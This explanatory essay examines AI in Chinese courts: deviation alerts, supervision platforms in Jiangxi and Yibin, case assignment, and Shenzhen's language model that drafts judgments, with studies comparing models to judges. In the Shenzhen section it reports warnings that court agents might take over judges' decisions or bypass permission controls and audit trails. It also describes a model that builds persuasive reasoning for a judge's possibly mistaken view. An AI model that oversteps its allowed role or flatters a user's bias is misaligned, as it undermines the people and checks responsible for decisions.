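Chinese judges have often complained that such systems return irrelevant cases. One cause was that older programs could miss when two phrases meant the same thing. For example, one judgment may use the legal term for a confession (坦白), while another says that the defendant voluntarily made incriminating statements. Today's language models are much better at recognizing such matches, but which facts should count when comparing cases is still a legal question.

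*How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) describes several systems that draw on past cases. The SPC's system, which opened to judges, lawyers and the public in 2018, recommends similar cases based on the facts, the type of dispute and the statutes involved. Beijing's Smart Judge also recommends an outcome, and a system in Hainan drafts a judgment from past decisions. Some courts use the same algorithms to send supervisors "abnormal judgment warnings", mostly about criminal sentences, when a decision falls outside the range of earlier ones.

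The following example, which is invented, shows how such a warning could work. A judge drafts a sentence of six months for theft. The software retrieves the ten most similar cases, in which the sentences were 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14 and 15 months. Their average is 12 months. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, is 2 months. Suppose the court treats everything within two standard deviations of the average as normal:

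normal band = 12 ± (2 × 2) = 8 to 16 months

The draft falls below the band, so the system issues an alert. But the judge chose a short sentence because the man had stolen medicine for his daughter and repaid the pharmacy the next day. If the search gave little weight to repayment and motive, the ten comparison cases may all have involved thieves who stole for profit. With different weights, the search might have found ten cases with the same spread but an average of eight months. The band would then run from 4 to 12 months, and the same draft would not trigger an alert.

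The judge's reaction also affects later cases. If the judge keeps the six-month sentence and it joins the ten in the comparison group, the lower edge of the band drops from 8 to about 6.2 months. If the judge raises the sentence to eight months to avoid the alert, the edge drops only to about 7.1. A colleague who later drafts seven months for a similar thief will get an alert only if the first judge raised the sentence. If judges often change sentences to avoid alerts, the band could narrow without anyone having decided that sentences should be more uniform.

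Someone has to choose how far a sentence may depart from those in similar cases before the software warns the judge. Two standard deviations is a common choice in statistics, but no law makes it the limit of a fair sentence. *Bridging or Widening the Gap?* (Bao, 2026) uses policy documents, a patent and reports from courts and procuratorates to trace how vague expectations of "case quality" become indicators and thresholds in evaluation software.

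### Must judges consult AI in every case?

A story spread in 2022 that Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and, if they reject its recommendation, explain why in writing. It seems to go back to Chen's July 2022 South China Morning Post article, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. Chen wrote that AI had "a role in every verdict" and drew on a paper by Xu Jianfeng, director of the SPC's information centre, and his colleagues. China Daily carried a milder version, in which a judge who rejects the recommendation is expected to give reasons for the record.

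*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) mentions no duty for judges to consult AI or to explain rejecting its recommendations, so it does not support the story that they must. It lists recommending similar cases as one kind of assistance, along with cataloguing files and correcting errors in documents. It also claims that the smart court reaches every judge's desktop, but it describes courts that pay for, build and run their own systems, which the Supreme People's Court then tries to connect. Papagianneas calls this pattern "fragmented experimentation" in his chapter *Smart Court Reform*.

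The newspaper article also changed some of the paper's numbers. Xu and colleagues claim that the smart court can cut judges' clerical work by more than 30%, but the article reported a cut of over a third in their average workload. The engineers estimated that the smart court saved the public 200,000 person-years of travel. The article gave this as 1.7 billion working hours, which is about right only if every hour of the year counts as a working hour.

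The SPC's rules don't support the story either. The 2020 guidance, then in force, requires a search only in the situations listed above, and a judge can do one in an ordinary database. Under Article 5 of the SPC's December 2022 Opinions on judicial AI, AI results serve only as a reference, and users may refuse AI help or stop using it at any time. The Opinions came five months after the article, so they cannot prove what courts required in July, but they are hard to reconcile with a national duty to consult AI.

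The rules have since moved somewhat closer to the story. According to Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public*, the SPC requires judges to search the new database for every case they hear. Finder describes a narrower duty that applies only when a judge is already doing a similar-case search. Even under the broader duty, people select and edit the cases that judges must consult, and judges remain free to ignore any AI recommendation. Caixin Global reported that by March 2026 the SPC's president was warning courts against relying too much on AI.

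Judges have the right to ignore AI, but Article 5 of the Opinions allows courts to use its results as a reference for "trial supervision and management" as well as for trials. Article 8 lists similar-case recommendations among the tools that help judges with their cases. Article 10 lists deviation alerts under judicial management, alongside tools that check for irregular conduct and corruption risks. An alert may therefore go to a court leader, who can ask the judge to explain the sentence.

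### Luo's fieldwork

In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) found through fieldwork and documents that some systems issue a warning when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some also propose corrections. Judges must justify the deviation to their court's leadership before they can proceed, which Luo regards as a presumption against independent reasoning. At one provincial high court, Luo heard this described as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu said their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before they finalised the text.

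Luo also describes judges who start from the outcome the system recommends and then look for precedents to support it, when they should start from the facts and the law. If this is common, it is a deeper change than a few corrected criminal sentences, because the judgment will still read as if the judge had reasoned independently.

It is hard to tell how common this constraint is. In his short article, Luo does not state how many judges he interviewed, in which courts, or how he chose them. The sample could be biased in either direction, because judges who dislike a system may be more willing to talk about it, while others may be afraid to criticise it. The phrase "multiple-choice justice" comes from a single court and concerns a drafting platform rather than an alert. Interviews can show that some judges feel constrained and how the constraint works, but not how many sentences the alerts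 change. To measure that, researchers would need the drafts from before and after each alert, which courts do not release.

Luo's account is compatible with the SPC's rules. The national rules let judges disregard the software, but a local court's leaders can use their ordinary powers to require a judge who does so to explain why. The 2022 story was therefore wrong about the national rules, though a judge in one of the courts Luo describes might find it fairly accurate.

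### Less arbitrary sentences or more copied mistakes

Two people who steal the same phone in the same way should not get six months and fifteen months because they had different judges. Such unexplained differences are unfair to the person with the longer sentence and can hide bribery. An alert reveals them before the judgment is final, when a mistake is still easy to correct. In principle, judges can still give an unusual sentence for a good reason, as long as it is within the range the law allows.

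In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia. They argue that common law courts look for reliability in the accuracy of each decision, which the parties can contest, while Chinese courts look for it in the system as a whole, under central oversight. Converging outputs can therefore count as a success in China and a warning sign in common law countries. A contributor to Supreme People's Court Monitor likewise thinks that the SPC's main motive for requiring searches is arguably internal administrative consistency rather than respect for precedent.

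Even a court that cares only about the whole system should worry about whether the earlier judgments were right. For a long time Chinese courts rarely applied the self-defence clause of the Criminal Law, and they often gave disproportionate sentences to people who had defended themselves. After two cases attracted wide public attention, the SPC encouraged courts to use the clause more freely. Software that relied on the older judgments would have flagged the first judges who applied the clause properly.

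Campaigns against particular crimes cause a similar problem, because judges tend to sentence more severely during them. If all ten earlier sentences in the invented theft case came from a campaign and were 50% longer, the band would run from 12 to 24 months, and an ordinary sentence of 11 months would trigger an alert. The preference for cases from the past three years keeps out old campaigns but not recent ones.

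The case data also has gaps. Beijing's courts decided 18,703 criminal cases in 2020, of which 15,540 appeared on China Judgments Online. In Tibet the figures were 2,907 and 1,172. A national comparison would therefore draw far more on Beijing's rulings than on Tibet's, while comparing cases only within a region would preserve regional differences that the programme is supposed to reduce. Systems in different provinces have reportedly already given conflicting results for the same case.

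Luo's most serious point is that internal court authorities, not the law, often define what counts as a similar case. The legislature's sentencing range for theft is published, but a court that sets the weights and thresholds in its software can make part of that range harder for judges to use without publishing anything. The SPC's edited database is more open because the public can read its cases, but its short descriptions omit many facts a judge would need for a close comparison. Ordinary judgments are far more numerous and usually more detailed, but nobody has checked most of them for mistakes.

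Similar-case searches are much easier to justify than alerts that go to a superior. A list of earlier decisions can correct a judge who has lost touch with normal practice, and it does little to hinder one who has good reasons to differ. An alert to a division chief gives the judge a personal reason to avoid every departure, including the justified ones. Little is known about the benefit. Officials credit Hainan's system with more uniform sentences and with halving the time to judgment, but uniform sentences are not necessarily fairer.

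Courts could keep most of the benefit by asking judges to explain a departure from the normal band in the judgment itself, as the 2020 guidance already requires when someone cites a Guiding Case. The prosecutor and the defendant could then dispute the reason on appeal. Lim and Akdemir observe that transparency in Chinese courts mainly lets supervisors see a judge's work, whereas in common law courts it lets the parties contest a decision. In the invented case, the judge would need only a sentence or two about the medicine and the repaid pharmacy, and later searches could find that explanation.

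## Supervision platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin, and automatic case assignment

The high court of Jiangxi province and the intermediate court of Yibin, a city in Sichuan, built platforms that can point court leaders to a sensitive case as soon as it is filed. A deviation alert reaches them only after the judge has drafted the judgment. Both platforms respond to the position leaders were in after the judicial responsibility reform. They could no longer stop a judgment by withholding their signature, but they still answered to their superiors when a case led to protests or a judgment contradicted a higher court.

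According to Papagianneas, judges in Yibin resisted supervision by appealing to their independence. Some courts tried to define leaders' supervisory powers with lists. Shenzhen's intermediate court drew up checklists of these powers in 2019, and Jilin's high court also listed things that leaders must not do. But leaders can use such lists only if they know which cases the lists cover. In Jiangxi, leaders relied on the personal judgment of the staff who registered new cases to identify them, and some sensitive cases reached the leadership too late.

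### The Four Types of case

Chinese courts use the name "Four Types" (四类案件) for sensitive cases that require a court leader's involvement. The SPC first listed them in 2015 and widened the list in its Guiding Opinions of November 2021. As Finder and Papagianneas (2022) explain in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, they are now cases that:

1. are major, difficult, complex or sensitive
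2. involve mass disputes or cause widespread public concern, and might affect social stability
3. might conflict with decisions of the same court or a higher court in similar cases
4. have prompted a report that the judge broke the law during the trial

The first type could cover a case in any area of law. In 2015 a difficult case counted only if it had a significant impact on society, but now a complicated divorce can qualify even if it affects only the family. A single murder that angers the public may belong to the second type even though a traffic accident with many victims may not, because the number of litigants is not decisive. The third type concerns decisions from the past three years and cases still before the courts, so an ordinary case can become one of the Four Types if a similar-case search finds contrary rulings.

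Courts can apply the same supervision to other cases, including those in which they plan to impose a death sentence or acquit. Fan Chuanming's (2024) study of how court leaders supervise trials, *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, also lists sentences below the legal minimum. Extra scrutiny of death sentences may save lives. Scrutiny of acquittals, however, works against the defendant, because a judge may have to justify an acquittal to a leader but can usually convict in a routine case without involving one.

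A panel must hear any case that belongs to the Four Types, even if a single judge would normally hear it. A court leader can follow the case, ask the panel to reconsider, send the case to a committee, change the presiding judge or other panel members, or seek guidance from the court above. The Guiding Opinions don't specify which measure suits which case, and they allow any other "necessary" measure within the leader's authority.

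Leaders may not change the panel's decision themselves, but they can still influence it. Fan points out that a panel must carry out the adjudication committee's decisions, and that people in leadership posts dominate these committees. If a panel refuses a leader's request to reconsider, the decision may therefore go to a body on which leaders have most of the votes. The professional judges' meeting also has some influence, although its advice is formally optional. A panel that rejects the advice may have to note this in the case system and face a leader's review.

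The Guiding Opinions require leaders to record their supervision in the case file and on the court's digital platform. According to Finder and Papagianneas, lawyers who inspect the file cannot see these records. Judges face penalties if they disobey supervision or conceal that a case belongs to the Four Types.

### Jiangxi: from the filing desk to the court leader

When a case enters Jiangxi's Trial e-Management Platform, software reads the digital file, extracts the main facts and compares them with other cases in the database. It then classifies the case and estimates its risk. If the case appears to be one of the Four Types, the platform sends it straight to a court leader, who has to choose a supervisory measure on the platform, which records the choice.

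Depending on the measure, the judge may then have to report on progress, reconsider a decision or present the case to a meeting of colleagues. The Jiangxi court's report does not list the options, but Papagianneas reasonably assumes that they resemble those in the 2021 Guiding Opinions.

When a case stays open past a time limit, the platform also adds it to a list of overdue cases, starts the supervision procedure and looks for the cause of the delay. It monitors 41 steps in the procedure, called "integrity risk nodes", and sends a warning if it detects an error at one of them. Judges get daily reminders to supply case data that the software cannot fill in. Higher courts may use the resulting data to evaluate judges and leaders.

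The platform's most unusual function deals with appeals. When an appeal court overturns a ruling or sends it back, the platform notifies the original judge and requests a reply. If the judge objects, the appeal judge can respond with reasons. If they still disagree, the platform helps assemble a committee from a central database of eligible staff to review the case. This gives junior judges a formal opportunity to challenge a higher court's decision, which is rare in a hierarchical court system.

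Few judges seem to have welcomed the platform. According to the Jiangxi report, first-instance judges were reluctant to object, appeal judges disliked it when those judges "talked back", and some local courts did not use the platform diligently. These admissions are among the few pieces of evidence about how people used either system, and they suggest that a discussion forum does not easily change the hierarchy between judges.

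Jiangxi's courts have another program with a similar name, the Judge e-Assistant, designed to reduce judges' workload. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it organises scanned documents, suggests laws and similar cases, and produces procedural documents at a click. Judges may welcome this help, but the program also records every decision they make along the way, and managers can use those records to supervise them closely.

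### Yibin: a response the leader cannot avoid

Yibin's court wrote its rules before it built its software. Its 2017 measures forbid leaders from giving oral instructions in cases they are not hearing. The court called such instructions a hidden form of the old approval system. A second set of rules in 2018 defined the Four Types in more detail, including labour disputes with many litigants, cases about criminal gangs, and lawsuits involving a government department of the same rank as the court.

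Suppose, to take an invented case, that 60 workers sue a factory for unpaid wages. The Yibin platform extracts the details and runs them through a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. It might ask whether the dispute concerns employment, and then whether the number of claimants exceeds a set limit. If the answers lead to a flag, the following happens:

1. A court leader receives the case, with a colour code that shows the progress of supervision.
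2. The leader either picks a measure from a list or declines to supervise. If the leader does neither, the platform records the failure to respond.
3. The platform stores the judge's identity, the grounds for the flag, the leader's reasons and measures, and the result.
4. If the court has classed this kind of case as especially sensitive, the court above also gets a warning. It can leave supervision to the lower court or take it over.

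The judge in the wage case may then have to report on its progress or consider earlier decisions that the leader sends. The leader may also attend the hearing or replace the judge. A leader who disagrees with the proposed ruling must refer it to a professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee.

Judges can also request supervision themselves with one click. This may appeal to a judge who is dealing with 60 angry workers and faces lifelong liability, because it brings a superior into the decision. Leaders can refuse these requests, so that judges don't pass on every hard case.

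The platform constrains judges most on procedure. Judges can ignore its warnings, but if a judge misses a deadline or breaks another procedural rule, the platform can freeze the case. The judge then cannot continue with the case until they have reported to a leader and the leader has released it.

Papagianneas gives no error rates for either platform. Sensitive cases are difficult to recognise. A rule that counts litigants will catch the wage claim, but it will also catch a traffic accident case that has 60 victims and isn't sensitive, and it will miss a murder that causes outrage a week later. On the day of filing, the file may contain no sign of how the public will react. Luo reports a related complaint from litigants, who say that keyword-based filing software may reject complex or unconventional claims.

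### Political intervention through a regular channel

Papagianneas sees the platforms as a way to reconcile the courts' legal and political tasks by giving political intervention a regular channel without disturbing routine judging. Ending sign-off made it harder for leaders to do favours for friends, but also to intervene when authorised. To allow only authorised intervention, a court must identify the few sensitive cases, make leaders act on them within fixed limits, and keep leaders out of the rest. He argues that software suits this purpose because the rules have an "if–then" form. If a case meets the criteria, the leader must respond, choose from a list and leave a record.

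The argument explains why the platforms monitor leaders as well as judges, which a desire to control judges would not explain by itself. It also fits the earlier finding that leaders avoided recording their interventions. When every measure starts with a click on the platform, it is recorded even if a junior judge would be afraid to record it.

Courts in other political systems also channel judges' work through software. Papagianneas cites a study of Israel's fully digital courts, whose system had built-in "walls and paths" for judges. In China, a similar design can have a different effect because the people who receive the warnings also have political duties and influence over judges' careers.

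His evidence shows how the platforms were designed, not how courts use them. The two reports come from the 2020 and 2021 editions of a yearly collection that presents successful projects as models for other courts. They are probably accurate about what the software can do, but a court that wants to serve as a model has a reason to exaggerate how much of judges' work its system covers. Leaders can also still talk to judges by phone or in person, which neither platform would record.

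Later evidence from Fan raises doubts about whether courts were finding sensitive cases reliably. He cites a 2023 figure that courts had marked only about 2% of cases as belonging to the Four Types. The true share may be small, but Fan also says judges avoid the label because they cannot close a marked case without a leader's agreement, and courts evaluate them partly by how many cases they close. Automatic detection was supposed to prevent this. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court told every provincial high court to build a system that alerts leaders when a judge fails to report one of the Four Types. It is unclear how many of these systems worked well by 2023.

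The other half of the argument, that automation protects routine judging, looks weaker now that review by court leaders (*yuehe*) has returned. According to Fan, the court's platform automatically sends draft judgments in the covered categories to a leader, who must clear them before the court can issue them. The leader may correct the wording but must send disagreements about substance back to the panel or on to a meeting or committee. Fan considers this a veto power, stronger than the earlier supervision of the Four Types. Such review now covers millions of cases a year, so leaders no longer intervene in only a few exceptional ones.

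The SPC's early 2024 guidance on this review also lets software influence which cases a leader must read. Courts may exempt types of cases in which "intelligent assistance" has already made rulings uniform, but they should return a type to compulsory review if appeals or reversals become too frequent. Leaders may therefore review fewer cases from a division whose judges follow the software's suggestions, but only as long as those judges keep ruling alike.

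### Who gets the case

A court leader who can choose which judge hears a case may be able to influence the outcome without supervising the judgment, because judges differ in how strictly they sentence, how readily they believe the police and how much they worry about their careers. According to China Justice Observer's *How Does the Chinese Court Decide Which Judge Will Hear Your Case?* (2019), Chinese courts long let their own staff choose the judge, then began to replace this practice with random assignment. *Algorithm as Manager*, a working paper on Chinese courts, dates the change to 2014–2020 and distinguishes courts that adopted random assignment from those that adopted machine learning.

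Manual assignment has advantages because a division chief knows which judges are overworked, which understand construction contracts and which are about to go on leave. But the same knowledge lets the chief give a case to the judge most likely to decide it a certain way, without discussing the outcome. Such influence is hard to prove, because the judge may decide honestly without knowing why they were assigned the case.

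Random assignment removes this influence only if the first draw stands. Imagine a division of five judges, two of whom would probably rule for a company that the division chief wants to help. A single random draw gives the company a 2 in 5 chance of getting one of them. If the chief can remove an unwelcome judge once and draw again from the other four, the chance becomes:

2/5 + (3/5 × 2/4) = 7/10

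One redraw therefore raises the company's chance from 40% to 70%, even though both draws were random, so the rules for replacing judges matter almost as much as the method of assignment.

The Supreme People's Court's July 2020 Opinions require courts to assign cases at random by default and to record on the platform any case they assign by hand. Leaders may replace a judge after assignment for reasons such as a conflict of interest, illness, a transfer or a corruption risk. Courts should also rotate the members of specialised teams and avoid leaving one type of case with the same judges for long. Without rotation, random assignment would have little effect where only one team handles land disputes and everyone knows how it rules.

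Software can also influence the result before the draw. The same Opinions call for courts to develop algorithms that separate simple from complex cases at filing, with staff in a supporting role. A case classified as simple may go to a fast-track team, so the classification can determine which judges are in the draw.

Under machine-learning assignment, a program uses past cases to predict which judge would best handle a new one. It might estimate how many hours the case will take, compare this with each judge's workload and experience, and choose the judge with the highest score. This could distribute work better than a lottery. But someone has to define a good result. If the program is trained to minimise appeals, for example, it may send disputes that are likely to cause protests to judges who tend to placate the stronger or louder party. This would make some outcomes more likely even though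 nobody in the court had chosen a judge for political reasons.

The practical benefit is uncertain too. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm, chosen at random, gave analysts their case lists. Algorithmic assignment reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, also varied at random, raised it by about 4 points. Checking environmental cases differs from judging, but the result suggests that managers know useful things about their staff that an algorithm can miss. It also suggests simple deadlines, which both Chinese platforms track, may speed up work more than a clever method of assignment.

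The most sensitive cases in China are largely exempt from random assignment. The 2020 Opinions say that court leaders should mostly receive their cases by designation and concentrate on the Four Types and cases that an appeal court has sent back. They encourage courts to identify, label and allocate such cases automatically. It is sensible to have experienced judges hear difficult cases, and a leader who presides in open court is more accountable than one who gives advice from an office. But software that flags a case as sensitive can also move it from an ordinary judge to someone with political responsibilities.

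Leaders can also undo a random assignment later if the case is flagged, because the 2021 Guiding Opinions let them change the panel. Under the 2020 rules, the court must promptly tell the parties when it replaces a judge, but it has to record the reason only on its own case platform, so the parties may not learn why. Courts could easily fix this by giving the parties the reason and the record of the original random assignment, so that they could object before the new judge hears the case.

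## Shenzhen's language model that drafts judgments

The platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin sort and monitor cases but leave the writing to the judge. In Shenzhen, a city of 18 million people bordering Hong Kong, a large language model has written first drafts of the reasons in judgments since 28 June 2024. The judge first reaches a provisional decision, and the model then drafts an argument for it. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes this as arguably the first time any court has systematically used a language model to write its opinions. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from Liu Zhuang, who teaches law at the University of Hong Kong. He interviewed about twenty of the city's judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has stayed in touch with them.

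### Building and training the model

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which sits above the city's district courts, began the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. It had too many cases for its judges, ChatGPT had just shown what language models could do, and the SPC's Opinions of December 2022 had encouraged courts to use AI. In an interview with the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), Liu says that the court provided money and seconded 11 judges to work on the project full time. They acted much like product managers, mainly making sure the software did what judges needed. According to a September 2026 white paper on the system, 40 judges have taken part in its development and more than 300 have tested it.

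The developers started with a leading Chinese language model of the time, roughly as large as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They then fine-tuned it by training it further on legal texts. These included all current laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations, judgments from China Judgments Online and the People's Court Case Database, and legal books and articles. They also used questions and answers from an internal website where court staff get advice on the law. Liu puts the training data at about two trillion Chinese characters. Judgments alone can hardly account for that, because even 150 million of them would have to average more than 13,000 characters each. The figure probably includes the general text used to train the base model.

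*ShiZhi* (2025) describes a small language model trained to write courts' reasons in criminal cases. Its developers used the facts of more than 110,000 cases, each paired with the reasons the court gave. In this kind of training, the model predicts the reasons from the facts, one piece of text at a time, and an algorithm adjusts it when the prediction differs from what the court wrote. The trained model chose the right charge in 86% of cases, and its text scored 70 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the courts' reasons. Word overlap is a weak test of legal quality because "the defendant intended to kill" and "the defendant never intended to kill" share almost all their words but have opposite meanings. The Shenzhen model's task is easier in one respect because the judge tells it the outcome.

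### From the case file to the draft

Suppose a woman sues her former business partner for 300,000 yuan that she says she lent him, and he replies that the money was his share of the profits. The system first reads her claim, his defence and the evidence. It then summarises the facts and identifies the point in dispute, which here is whether the transfer was a loan. According to the white paper, going through a file could once take a whole day and now takes tens of minutes in certain cases.

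Before the hearing, the system suggests questions for the judge to ask, such as why the parties never signed a contract. The court thinks this helps inexperienced judges most. During the hearing, the system can also point out inconsistencies in the parties' statements. In China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), the judge Fu Luqi says it spotted discrepancies in loan agreements, which prompted further questions and helped settle a long-running dispute in one hearing.

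Drafting is the system's main function. Once the judge has provisionally decided that the money was a loan, the system looks up the relevant articles in a legal database, and the model uses them to write the reasons. This method, known as retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent an article of law. Liu considers the remaining risk of factual errors very low and says many judges who have used the system agree. One reason he gives is that Chinese judgments rest on statutes and cannot cite earlier cases, which leaves the system less to search for. He slightly overstates the limit on citing cases, because a court must respond in its judgment when a party cites a Guiding Case.

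Retrieval solves only part of the problem, since an article can be real and still be the wrong one. A database can supply the articles on loans, but someone still has to decide whether the case is about a loan. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) describes results from LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI. The models were good at predicting sentences and calculating damages, but much worse at citing specific articles or applying them accurately. Newer models may well do better.

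The courts tried out a module for checking new filings in January 2024 and extended the system to all civil and commercial cases that June. Modules for administrative and criminal cases followed, and the system now covers more than 90% of case types and 85 procedures. The risks are greater in criminal cases. In a plea leniency case, the judge may only need to confirm the prosecutor's recommended sentence and let the model write the reasons. Nobody has to set out the arguments against that sentence unless the defence objects.

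In 2026 the courts added agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. When a judge asks a question about a case, the agent works out what to look up in the file before it answers. Some agents specialise in one kind of dispute and do tasks such as legal calculations. Others track the procedure, remind the judge of the next step and, once the judge confirms, produce routine documents or archive the file.

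The Shenzhen court issued the *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* with the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data and a Tsinghua University institute. The guidelines warn that an agent may misunderstand an instruction, depart from legal procedure, leak data or take over decisions that belong to a judge. They forbid courts to delegate rulings or approvals to agents, feed them unvetted data, let them use uncertified components, or bypass permission controls and audit trails. The ban on delegating rulings may be the hardest to apply, because even arithmetic can require deciding a disputed point. An agent calculating the interest on a loan, for example, must first settle the date on which interest began.

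### The judge decides and the model argues

Liu and Li found that the judge typically makes a first decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the text. They expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because the judge will still be responsible for the judgment.

This order avoids the anchoring that Wu and Lin observed among prosecutors in Shanghai, but it creates a different danger, which grows as the model's writing improves. A judge who writes the reasons for a decision may find that they don't hold together, and may change the decision. A language model can produce an orderly argument for almost any decision. Liu calls the possible result an "echo of bias", in which the judge's first view comes back with carefully selected facts and well-organised reasoning that make it look more convincing.

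In the loan case, the file might contain a message from the partner mentioning "my half of the March profits". A judge who has to explain that message in writing may start to doubt that the money was a loan, whereas a model drafting reasons for why it was a loan may dismiss the message in half a sentence or leave it out.

Liu's worry remains untested in real cases. He said in 2026 that there was not yet enough evidence for it and that it was mainly his concern as a researcher. He and Li report an experiment with real judges that gave mixed evidence. The effect could even be the opposite, because people often find it easier to spot flaws in text they did not write. Courts could reduce the danger by having the model draft reasons for both outcomes before the judge chooses, but that would double the reading, and the system is supposed to save time.

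The judge's first decision is also less independent than Liu and Li's pattern suggests. Before the judge makes it, the model has already summarised the facts, named the disputed issues and proposed questions for the hearing. If the summary omits the message about profits, the judge may never ask about it. Liu says that AI makes no substantive judgments in Shenzhen, but deciding what a trial is about comes close to making one. Some people inside the courts similarly fear that software which drafts judgments goes beyond assistance and influences the decision.

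The system records its own analysis, the points where the judge made decisions, and what the judge did on the platform. These records help trace errors. A court leader could also use them to see that one judge accepted a ten-page draft within two minutes, or that another rewrites every draft from scratch.

### How much faster the judges work

Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to the court. Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, adds that this was 261 more than the average in Guangdong province. The increase implies an average of 495 cases in 2024. But China Daily wrote at the start of 2025 that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges who handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting figure:

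| Comparison | Earlier figure | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per judge, from the court's own figures | 495 | 744 | 50% |
| Cases per judge, starting from China Daily's figure | about 597 | 744 | 25% |
| All cases in the city's courts | over 700,000 | 773,828 | under 11% |

China Daily's figure may include cases still open at the end of the year, which would make it too high to compare with closed cases. The court also says that each judge closes 60% more cases a month than before the launch, which implies about 465 a year before the system. This is compatible with the court's average of 495 for 2024, when judges had the system for half the year. The 50% figure may therefore be correct for cases closed per judge.

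Part of the rise, however, seems to come from a smaller number of judges. Dividing 773,828 cases by 744 per judge gives about 1,040 judges in 2025, 11% fewer than China Daily reported. In the first results, from July to September 2024, civil and commercial judges closed an average of 49 cases a month, up 48.5% from 33 the year before. Their total rose by only 31%, which suggests that about 12% fewer judges shared the work. If the courts had stopped counting judges who mainly do management, the average would have risen without anyone working faster. If judges had left and the others had absorbed their cases, the software might explain more of the rise.

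The claimed gain is at least possible. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year can spend about four hours on each of 495 cases, but only 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of 744, so the system would have to save about 80 minutes per case. China Daily reports that preparing a document now takes under five minutes instead of an hour, and that judges also save time reading files. Hainan's high court, which has a separate drafting system, says written judgments take 70% less time, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

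But comparing the same courts before and after the launch cannot show that the software caused the increase, because anything else that changed would also affect the figures. The white paper itself attributes part of the increase to better trial management, more specialised case handling and measures to motivate staff. The mix of cases may have changed too. If one lender files thousands of nearly identical claims, judges can close them quickly with or without AI, which raises the average.

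A better method, called difference-in-differences, would compare the change in Shenzhen with the change in courts that did not have the system. Suppose that judges in those courts closed 100 more cases each in 2025 than in 2024. The estimated effect of the system would then be 249 − 100 = 149 cases per judge. This method would require the other courts' averages for both years, but Zheng reports only how far Shenzhen was ahead of the province in 2025.

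The court also says that the appeal rate fell by 48% and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65%. If the judgments improved that much, this matters more than speed. But losing parties may also appeal less often because the reasons sound more convincing, whether or not the decision is right. The intermediate court uses the same system as the district courts whose appeals it hears. If the software identifies the same disputed issues for both the trial judge and the appeal judge, they may agree more often even when both have missed something.

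### Language models compared with human judges

Liu told 第一财经 in June 2026 that AI could not yet judge facts and would not be able to for a long time. He expected judges to keep working with the model in the same way for at least ten years. Experiments that give models and human judges the same case can partly test his view.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed to deserve sympathy. On average, the judges gave little weight to precedent and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done.

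The same researchers then used a more ordinary case, in which a passenger sues the driver after a car accident. The court has put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming judge must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota judge must apply the law of the state most closely connected with the case, which in this experiment was the state where both people lived. If the accident happened in Kansas and both lived in Nebraska, the passenger should get $250,000 from the Wyoming court but $750,000 from the South Dakota court.

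The 61 federal judges in the original study chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly every time. The judges may have done better than their score suggests, because South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion and some of them may have used it deliberately. The paper also discusses the view that judges help the law develop when they depart from its letter for the sake of justice.

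Models also seem to sentence more consistently than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, and found significantly less variation among the models' sentences. But consistent sentences can share a bias. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) examined whether models acting as judges treat cases differently according to features such as ethnicity, party membership or the level of the court. It found marked demographic bias, which increased with predictive accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a model that learns to match past sentences more closely also learns the biases in them. The paper reports a dataset of 177,100 case facts, which is large enough to reveal patterns that an experiment with one or two cases would miss.

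These experiments mainly tested how models apply the law. They don't settle Liu's claim about facts, because the researchers supplied the facts. The war crimes case came with a statement of agreed facts, and in the accident case an earlier judge had already written the findings. Fact-finding also includes quite different tasks. The Shenzhen system already compares loan agreements and finds discrepancies, but none of these experiments tested whether a model can decide whether to believe a nervous witness. Ten years is a long forecast, given that Posner and Saran found some older models slightly worse than the judges at following the law and newer ones perfect. Liu's argument from responsibility is stronger, because Chinese rules reserve the decision for judges however capable the models are.

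If models apply the law more reliably than judges, Shenzhen's procedure wastes much of that ability. A judge who chose the wrong state's law and asked GPT-5 to draft the reasons would probably get a capable defence of the mistake. The model would be more useful if it showed the judge when its own analysis led to a different result. But if the system recorded the difference and a court leader could read the record, the judge would face the same pressure that a deviation alert creates.

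### From Shenzhen to the rest of the country

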